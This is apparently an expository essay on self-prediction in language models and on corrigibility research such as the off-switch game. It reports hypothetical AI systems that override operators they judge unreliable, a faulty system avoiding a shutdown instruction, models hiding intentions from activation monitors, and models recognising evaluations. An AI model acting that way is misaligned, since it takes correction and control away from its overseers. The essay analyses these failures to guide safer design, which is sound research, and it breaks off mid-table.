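The agent should take the $10, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5 because of Löb's theorem. According to this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

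Suppose P is provable. The agent then finds the proof and takes the $5, because $5 is more than $0. The first half of P is true, since the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. It therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

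Taking the $10 would have given the agent $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because the $10 looks worthless only because the agent doesn't take it. Thinking longer doesn't correct the error.

The example depends partly on the order of the steps. An agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one it finds takes the $10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But in a more complicated world, a spurious proof can be shorter than the correct one.

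A related problem arises when the agent is certain it won't take the $10. The probability of an outcome given an action is normally defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, so here it is 0/0, which is undefined. Joyce's point that an action's own probability drops out of the calculation therefore doesn't help a theory that uses this definition here.

Gaifman's rule would exclude the spurious reason, because that reason depends on the agent choosing the $5. But the rule is hard to state in a form that a program can follow while reasoning about its own code. People seem to manage by thinking only about what each option would bring them. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent that can predict itself. They don't expect real machines to fail in exactly this way.

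One proposed repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random and learns from the result. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore, so the repair depends on limiting self-prediction. One version makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

Exploration causes direct losses. If the agent faces the choice 1,000 times and takes the $5 in 1% of cases, it loses $50 out of a possible $10,000. A coding agent that deleted 1% of its user's folders to learn what happens could do far more damage.

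Exploration can also mislead a system, because an action may have different results when it is rare and unpredictable than when it is a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing is profitable. But if it stole as a policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

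### Which limits are strict

Contradiction makes self-prediction impossible only when the agent's action depends on its forecast in a way that makes every forecast wrong, and developers can often remove that dependence. Chance also prevents the agent from predicting a single random outcome with certainty, but the agent can still state the probabilities exactly.

The limit from time rules out a method that is both fast and exact for every program, but approximate forecasts can avoid it. Suppose a coding agent has deleted something without asking during 20 of its last 1,000 overnight tasks. It can tell its user that there is about a 2% chance of this happening tonight, without simulating any of its own reasoning. The estimate will be good if tonight's task resembles the earlier ones and the agent hasn't changed since then. But anyone with a log of those tasks could make the same forecast, so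 its accuracy wouldn't show that the agent has any special knowledge of itself.

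## How well language models predict their own behaviour

An agent's forecast of its own behaviour is worth more than a log of its past tasks only if the agent has privileged access, meaning information about itself that someone observing its behaviour lacks. Whether language models have such access is an empirical question on which researchers disagree.

The research covers four abilities that are easy to confuse. A coding agent might predict its answer to a question, such as whether old test outputs are worth keeping. It might predict whether it will succeed at a task, or what it will do during a night of work on a real server. It might also report its internal state, such as a concept its network is representing at that moment. A model can have one ability without the others, and most of the evidence below concerns predicting answers to questions.

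### The basic test and its control

In the simplest test, a researcher asks a model how it would answer a question, then asks the question in a fresh conversation and compares the answer with the prediction. The conversation has to be fresh because a model that could see its prediction could match it by repeating it.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) added two precautions. They asked the model to predict a property of its answer, such as the second letter, because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer. If a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", for example, it should predict "u". They also didn't let the model reason in writing first, since it could then write out its answer and read off the letter.

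A correct prediction doesn't show privileged access, because some answers are obvious to everyone. Any capable model can predict that another will answer 36 when asked for 9 × 4. Other answers are easy to predict because the model gives them most of the time.

The test therefore needs a second model for comparison. Both models train on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and then predict its answers to new kinds of question. If the first model relies only on those examples and general knowledge, the second should predict about as well. If the first does clearly better, it may be using information that the examples don't contain.

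### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples from six sets of tasks, such as completing Wikipedia sentences, and tested it on six other sets. The table shows how often the predictions were right for two of the models.

| Model to predict | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

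Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. A lack of examples doesn't seem to explain them either, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

The ability depended on the training. Before it, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, both models mispredicted themselves slightly more than half the time, and the older GPT-3.5 beat its control by only 0.8 percentage points.

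The trained models also predicted their less likely answers quite well. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". In a test of this kind, training a model on its own answers cut the average gap between predicted and real frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's answers cut the gap only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so the models can't have learned these frequencies directly from them.

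Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about the model itself. Where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, so they had only partly followed the change. After an update, some of an agent's statements about itself may still describe the previous version.

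The models failed to predict properties of their longer answers. They did no better than guessing the most common outcome when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally working out its next word and then finding the property it was asked about. This can work for a short answer like "Fuji", but a model writes a review one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it.

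Privileged access also gave no advantage in predicting whether a model will abandon its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did so with 76.5%, both well above the 50% baseline. An operator could therefore get a useful forecast of this behaviour, but would have no reason to prefer the model's own forecast.

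### Privileged access or similarity

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) question whether the advantage shows privileged access. Llama and GPT-4o had different training data and may learn different patterns easily. Llama might learn its own habits faster than GPT-4o can simply because they are patterns that Llama learns easily.

To control for this, Song and colleagues compared 21 open models, some of them nearly identical, such as two versions of one model that started training from different random values. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how much more probable the model found one than the other. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. They then compared its stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

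A model with privileged access to itself should state preferences that match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such effect. The match depended on how similar two models were, and being the same model added nothing. It was weak throughout, with correlations of at most 0.25. A second experiment, in which the models chose between possible next words, gave the same result.

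The two studies can both be right. Song and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to predict themselves, and untrained models did poorly in the earlier study too. Song and colleagues' questions were also about English rather than about what the model would write, so a model could answer well without using its own probabilities. Using a near twin as the control also leaves the original model little room to do better, because a twin that behaves almost exactly like the original can predict it by working out what it would do itself.

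Binder and colleagues had no control models that were nearly identical to the model being predicted, so similarity could account for part of the advantage of 13 to 17 points. Repeating their experiment with increasingly similar control models would show how much. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same or less computation. Song and colleagues tested whether models could report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy"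 sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models could make the same inference from the text.

This standard suits operators, who have little reason to ask an agent about itself if a quick look at its output gives the same information. It is still unclear whether ordinary models meet it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports results that neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without further training, and proposes testing for it by training a different model to predict the first one's responses.

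### Forecasts without special training

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ten models without training them to predict themselves. In one task, a model predicted the word at a given position in its own response, from first to tenth. In another, it saw one of its responses and had to identify which of five similarly worded questions had produced it. Scores on the word task ranged from 38.2% to 60.4%.

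On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had not trained on the target's answers, so this control is weaker than the one in *Looking Inward*. A model might predict itself better only because it has the same writing habits as its target, and another model could learn those habits from examples.

Naphade and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict the choices it makes after long reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned through each ethical dilemma ten times, which showed how often it chose each option. Then, without written reasoning, it either answered the dilemma immediately or predicted what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

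Asking for a prediction may just make the model consider the dilemma more carefully, so that its answer happens to resemble the one it would reach by reasoning. This is a simpler explanation than the model forecasting a long process. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence for it in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which spread its attention more widely over the text when predicting. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

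### Explanations that help others predict a model

A model can also help people predict its behaviour by explaining its decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model would judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol, once with the explanation and once without it.

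The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Any sensible explanation might help, even one from a model with no information about how the decision was made. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

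| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations helped more than another model's in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. Models in most families could have drawn on written reasoning that the other model didn't see, but the Gemma models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage. The advantage is small, however. Explanations from another model, which had not been trained on the first model's decisions, provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

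Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so an operator who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

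The explanations helped least in such moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for judgements about diabetes. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimate that a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%, and the measured gain was less than half of that.

### Reporting what drives a choice

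An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows what drove the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes how Plunkett and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to give each feature of a case a randomly chosen weight when classifying it. The models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't work them out from common sense.

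Suppose a model learns to choose between servers and gives price three times as much weight as speed. When it later reports that price matters most to it, it may be drawing on the process that makes the choice, or it may be recalling "price matters most to me" as a fact stored during training. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

A model's report about itself can be accurate even if it is a recalled fact, and an operator may not care where it came from, but the source matters when the model changes. If further training makes the model give more weight to speed, a report based on its current decision process would change too, while a recalled fact could stay the same.

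According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as taking risks, and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, said that its code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training data may already have linked such code with descriptions of it, so the model wouldn't need to inspect itself to describe its code.

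### Predicting success

Predicting whether an answer will be right is a different task from predicting the answer. For example, a model may correctly predict that it will name Sydney as Australia's capital, but wrongly predict that this answer will be correct. The model can work out its own answer internally, but whether that answer is true depends on facts outside the model.

Binder and colleagues review earlier studies in which models estimated their chance of answering a factual question correctly before answering it. Several found that models trained to make such estimates could apply the skill to new kinds of question. In one of these, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) also used a second model as a control, with mixed but generally positive results. They tested models at the level of GPT-3, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

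An agent's success at a task depends on even more factors that the model can't see. For example, a server failure at 3 a.m. could stop a coding agent from finishing a database migration overnight. The operator's log of similar migrations might be a better guide to the outcome than any self-assessment by the model.

### Detecting an internal state

The fourth ability concerns what is happening inside the network, and it need not involve a prediction. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested it by altering a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. In one example, he recorded the model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated prompt, and asked whether it noticed an injected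 thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one related to loudness or shouting.

Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and only when Lindsey added it at the right depth and strength. He warns that other details in their reports may be invented. In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's response, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. A model's statement about what it meant to do can therefore depend on its internal state, but altering that state can make the statement wrong.

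Singh and colleagues question whether such experiments show that models can detect interference with their activations, because a model might only notice that something is unusual. To distinguish these possibilities, they added cases in which a written instruction, such as "You are obsessed with X", pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these cases as injected thoughts, and they still confused written instructions with injected thoughts when "manipulation through the text" was one of the possible answers. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

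In some experiments, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A later re-examination found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better. In one comparison with three possible labels, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and the classifier 50%. The models' success therefore didn't show that they had access to their activations.

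Singh and colleagues also hold that introspection requires an internal representation of the model's own state, separate from the processing that produces an answer. A model that predicts its answer by working it out internally would not meet this condition, though an operator who only wants a correct forecast doesn't need the model to meet it.

Language models can be trained to report some facts about their internal workings. Some models send each word through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report which expert they had ranked highest for a given word. Researchers can check the answers exactly, and for one of the models a guess would be right once in 256 tries. But a model that can correctly name an expert may still be unable to tell its user whether it will delete a folder.

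Controlling an internal state seems to be harder. Aoki and colleagues had four open models repeat the same sentence 50 times. After each repetition, they gave the model a score that depended on its activations, without telling it how. Some models changed their activations in the rewarded direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Reliable control would worry developers who monitor activations for signs of unsafe intentions, because a model could use it to hide those intentions.

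### From answers to actions

In the experiments by Binder, Naphade, Mayne and their colleagues, models answered questions rather than acting on a real system. An agent working overnight may take hundreds of steps, each depending on what the earlier ones found. If its user asks in the evening whether it would delete anything without checking, neither of them knows that at 2 a.m. the disk will be full and the largest folder will be named "temp". The models failed to predict their own film reviews, which suggests that an agent will also predict such a long sequence of its own actions poorly unless a simple rule determines the outcome.

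Pressure also makes self-prediction harder. A user's "Are you sure?" changes some of a model's answers, and an error message or an urgent deadline might similarly change an agent's actions, but an evening conversation about deletion includes none of that pressure.

An operator can also use the basic test for actions. She asks the agent what it would do in a described situation, then recreates that situation many times in an isolated copy of the server, each time with a fresh agent that can't see the prediction. She should also compare the agent's prediction with one based on its earlier runs, because an agent that rarely deletes anything without asking will nearly always be right when it predicts that it won't.

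### What "I would not do that" tells an operator

Lindsey distinguishes accurate self-reports from grounded ones, which would change if the state they describe changed. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only because training taught it to say so. Similarly, an agent may have learned to say that it never deletes files without permission, whether or not it has learned to behave that way.

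An agent's statement that it would not delete without asking is weaker evidence the more often unreliable agents say the same. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 90% chance that a new agent reliably asks before deleting. If a reliable agent would always say "I would not do that" and an unreliable one would say it 90% of the time, hearing it raises her confidence only to 91%. If unreliable agents said it only 20% of the time, her confidence would rise to 98%.

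An admission can be much stronger evidence. In this example, only an unreliable agent would say that it might delete files without asking, so a single such answer would prove the agent unreliable. Real models also make false admissions, but an unexpected admission is still a good reason to investigate before giving an agent access to important files.

A specific answer is more useful than a general promise because the operator can test it. If the agent says it would keep the test outputs because they may be the only copy, she can check what it does with a folder that has a backup and with one that doesn't. Results from Mayne and colleagues suggest that such reasons often help predict similar cases, although GPT-5.2's reversal shows that a clearly stated principle can fail to predict what the model does in the next case.

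Running an agent in a concrete situation is usually better evidence of what it will do than asking it, as Binder and colleagues point out about their own tasks. But tests can miss rare behaviour. An agent that deletes files in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 test runs without a deletion. An agent may also behave differently in a test, since Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models recognised they were being evaluated. They also leave open whether explanations would remain as useful if a model had a reason to hide how it makes its decisions.

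## How a wrong model of the operator weakens human control

An agent that underestimates its user's judgement may take away her chance to correct it. Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a folder and predicts that its user would refuse. It could conclude that the folder matters to her and leave it alone. But if it thinks she often refuses harmless requests by mistake, it could conclude that she is better off if it deletes the folder without asking.

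Instead of acting on a forecast of an operator's decision, a system can defer, which means waiting for the decision or yielding to it. Researchers have studied when a system has a reason to defer and how errors in its model of the operator can remove that reason.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action and has three options:

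- It can act immediately, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the person what it wants to do and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but only she knows what the action is worth to her. "Acting immediately" means doing anything that bypasses her decision, from deleting a folder without asking to disabling the off switch.

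Suppose the robot thinks there is a 95% chance the action is worth +10 to her and a 5% chance it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 on average. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is nearly sure the action is good.

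Waiting helps only because the robot learns something from her decision. If she is reliable and the robot can already predict her decision with certainty, it knows whether the action is good and gains nothing by asking. It also gains nothing if her decision is unrelated to the action's value. If she would approve anything, waiting is worth 8.5, the same as acting, and if she would refuse everything, it is worth 0, the same as switching off.

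A forecast based only on a user's overall approval rate treats her as equally likely to approve a good deletion and a bad one, so an agent that relies on it expects no benefit from asking her.

### How unreliable the person can be

People make mistakes, and a robot should sometimes take this into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

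Suppose the person in the example makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 20 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This equals 8.5 when e is 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. If the robot believes that she errs more often than that, it stops waiting.

| Person's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 | 8.50 |
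| 2% | 9.29 | 8.50 |
| 9.5% | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| 15% | 7.93 | 8.50 |

If an operator's true error rate is 2% but the robot estimates it at 15%, the robot overrides her even though she is reliable. This leaves her worse off by an average of 0.79 per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, about 50 bad actions go ahead, where she would have allowed only one.

Because most actions are good, wrongly refusing good ones loses far more value in total than wrongly approving bad ones. Suppose a careless person approves every good action and 86% of bad ones, about the share of dangerous commands that got past Anthropic's testers. Waiting for that person's decision still has an expected value of 8.64, so a robot that maximises expected value would keep asking. The same robot would bypass a cautious person who stops every bad action but also refuses 11% of good ones, because waiting would then have an expected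 value of only 8.46.

A robot with an accurate model of the person can also override her because it is too sure of itself. If it thinks the chance of a bad outcome is 0.5% instead of 5%, it will wait only for someone who errs less than about 1% of the time, so it would bypass the person with the 2% error rate even if it knew that rate exactly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution:

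incentive to wait = variance × responsiveness − |mean| × chance of correction

The mean is the robot's best estimate of an action's value, and the variance measures how unsure the robot is about that value. Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow an action when its value rises slightly. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more incentive to wait when it is more uncertain, and less when the person is less responsive.

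A developer could therefore make a robot defer more by making it less certain. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value for the person, and the loss was greater when the robots had more actions to choose from.

*The Off-Switch Game* modelled human mistakes with the noisily rational choice formula, in which people err less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis beyond this formula.

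### Orders that look like mistakes

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about how good the action is, but a real system has to learn what its operator values, often from her instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order each round, infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and then decides whether to obey.

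If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is correct, a robot that infers what she wants as well as possible does better than one that always obeys. The inferring robot can notice when an order doesn't fit her others and do what she probably wants instead. The less reliable she is, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly from her orders.

This advantage can disappear if the model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions rule out the way the person really behaves. More data doesn't correct this. Suppose a coding agent assumes that its user cares only about free disk space and fast tests, and always wants more of both. Deleting the old test outputs improves both. If she orders the agent to keep them because they include the only copy of a result, no weighting of space against speed would make keeping them the best choice, so the agent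 treats her order as a mistake and disobeys it.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. A developer who is unsure what matters to users should therefore include too many considerations rather than too few.

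A wrong estimate of the person's reliability is sometimes harmless. One kind of robot infers the preferences that make her orders most likely. If it assumes she is half as reliable as she really is, it infers preferences twice as strong, but their ranking stays the same and so do its actions. The robot that performs best when the model is right is more sensitive to this error because it also uses prior beliefs about her preferences. If it underestimates her reliability, it gives her orders too little weight compared with those beliefs.

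Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its model would have led it to take the ordered action after seeing only that order. A correct model should nearly always pass this check. If the robot's model doesn't, the robot obeys every order from then on. In simulations, the test helped robots whose models had missing features and did not harm the others.

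Even a person who never errs may not fully reveal her goal through her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling", which appears when an action that suits the person's real goal would suit another goal equally well. Suppose a user wants either to free space while keeping her results or only to free space, and the agent considers the two goals equally likely. She clears the cache. This is her only good option if she wants to keep her results, but if she only wants space, deleting the test outputs would be just as good, so she would clear the cache only half the time. Bayes' rule then gives the first goal a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds, and that one action can't raise the agent's belief any higher, however rational she is.

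### Faults that the system can't detect

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the case for using uncertainty to make a system defer to people assumes the system has no serious programming errors. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a system learns a person's goals while trying to serve them.

In Carey's example, a system has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it count a harm as a benefit. One action is worth +2 to the person half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe alternative is always worth +1. When the action is harmful, a system with the error values it at +54 and takes it whatever the person orders. This happens in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average result. No other outcome is worth more than +2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

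The operator's shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to gain more by continuing. The system is uncertain about her preferences but not about the part of its program that contains the error, so it can't learn from her instruction that something is wrong.

Carey then considers a system that must shut down when told to, whatever it calculates. The person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. The person then gets 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid receiving the shutdown instruction, it does so, and the average becomes negative again.

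Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't solve this. With a large reward, even a working system shuts itself down, and the person gets nothing. The developer could instead offer exactly the reward the system would have expected from continuing. In Carey's version of this idea, the system accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it worse off, but avoids the button if that would leave it even slightly better off.

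Carey also shows how a system could pass the test for missing features and still be dangerous. Suppose a coding agent represents both archiving and deleting a folder as "clear the folder". Its user archives old folders every week. The agent predicts perfectly that she will clear them, so its model appears correct, but when it takes over the job, it deletes them.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a self-modifying system might develop a similar blind spot. It could discard concepts such as consent or deception because they don't improve its performance on a narrow measure. A person's later corrections about consent would look to the system like noise or isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

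### When the agent knows something the user doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops this assumption and shows that the robot may have a reason not to wait for the person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In one example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

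| User's system | Value of running code for 1.0 | Value of running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. She does best to refuse with version 1.0, where the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and to approve with version 2.0, where the average of −1 and +5 is positive. The overall value is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

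The agent can do better by running the code for 1.0 immediately, which risks little, and asking only about the code for 2.0. A user who knows this policy can tell from the question which code the agent has. The overall value rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

Giving the user more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, the best agent always asks her before running code. When she knows the full number, the best agent runs one kind of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the user makes fewer decisions.

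Garber and colleagues also show that if the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. In the first example, it would only have to say which version the code is for. The user could then approve only the two combinations that work, which gives an average value of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, better than either policy above. But when communication is only partial, being able to send one more message sometimes makes the best agent defer less.

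These results still assume that asking has no downside. With the earlier numbers, waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth only 1 more than acting. If interrupting her takes away more than 1 in value, the agent has no reason to ask.

### Deference by rule

A system could instead follow a rule to defer, whatever it predicts about the operator. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two approaches that don't depend on uncertainty about the person's goals. Developers can modify a system's rewards to make it indifferent to being shut down, or build it to act as if it will never be shut down, so that it has no reason to prevent shutdown.

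Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system working. He proposes a small, simple module that overrides the system when it receives a shutdown command. Ideally, developers could rigorously verify the module's code. Even if the rest of the system has the wrong goals and beliefs, it must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Carey considers this feasible but doesn't show how to build it.

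An AI that always waits for the operator must accept the operator's mistakes. In the first example, waiting for someone who errs 15% of the time loses 0.58 per decision compared with acting. Milli and colleagues point out that an obedient robot can never do better than the person's orders. In the file example, always asking without explanation loses 0.75 even though the user is rational.

Wrongly overriding the reliable person results in a loss of 0.79, so the two errors are similar in size. But an operator can loosen the rule later if she finds that an agent defers too much, whereas an agent that disables its off switch takes away her means of correcting it. This is a good reason to accept some loss from deference while operator models are unreliable. Milli and colleagues similarly conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but err on the side of obedience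 for now.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. A coding agent could decide whether to ask about a cache file by predicting whether its user would give permission, but stop whenever she tells it to, without first estimating whether she is right. The system in Carey's example that must shut down on command works this way, following its own inferences until it is told to shut down.

### Widening the margin when predictions fail

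Robots that move among people can't ask permission for every step, so they have to rely on predictions of what people will do. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that makes a robot more cautious when its predictions start to fail.

Fisac and colleagues give the example of a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The drone assumes that she will take the most direct route to her destination, apart from some noise. It uses the noisily rational choice formula, in which b normally measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Fisac and colleagues instead treat b as a measure of how well the model fits her. If she walks around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, she is behaving sensibly, but the model can't explain her route. Lowering b makes the drone's forecast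 less certain, which is the right response whether she is behaving erratically or the model is wrong.

After each step she takes, the drone updates its belief about b with Bayes' rule:

new belief in b ∝ old belief in b × probability of her step given b

Suppose she can step straight ahead, left or right, and each sideways step adds 0.3 metres to her route. The drone considers two values of b and is 90% confident in the higher one, under which the model fits well. She then steps left.

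| | Model fits well (b = 10) | Model fits badly (b = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the step | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of a step to the left | 4.5% | 33.2% |
| Product of the two | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Belief after the step | 55% | 45% |

If she steps left again, the drone's confidence that the model fits well falls to 14%. The probability it gives to her next step being left rises from 7% at the start to 17% after one left step and 29% after two. The drone rejects any route with more than a 1% chance of a collision at any moment, so it has to keep further away from her as the forecast spreads out. The real system uses about ten values of b and gradually gives old observations less weight, so its confidence can recover when she becomes predictable again.

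Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone. When people walked around a spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone generally stayed farther from them than drones with b fixed at 10 or 0.05, and reached its destination faster. When people headed for a destination missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't.

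A coding agent could use the same idea by asking about more actions when its user starts to refuse requests it expected her to approve. However, the drone observes every step the person takes, while an agent that acts without asking doesn't learn whether its user would have agreed. It would therefore need to keep asking about a random sample of the actions it confidently expects her to approve. The method also can't detect errors like the confusion between archiving and deleting, because the predictions appear correct in those cases.

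### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes mistaken assumptions about both the pedestrian and the safety driver, who sat in the car to supervise it.

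The software predicted an object's path from its type and past movement. For example, it gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and the woman was crossing where there was none. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Each time it changed her classification, it also left her earlier positions out of the prediction.

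| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
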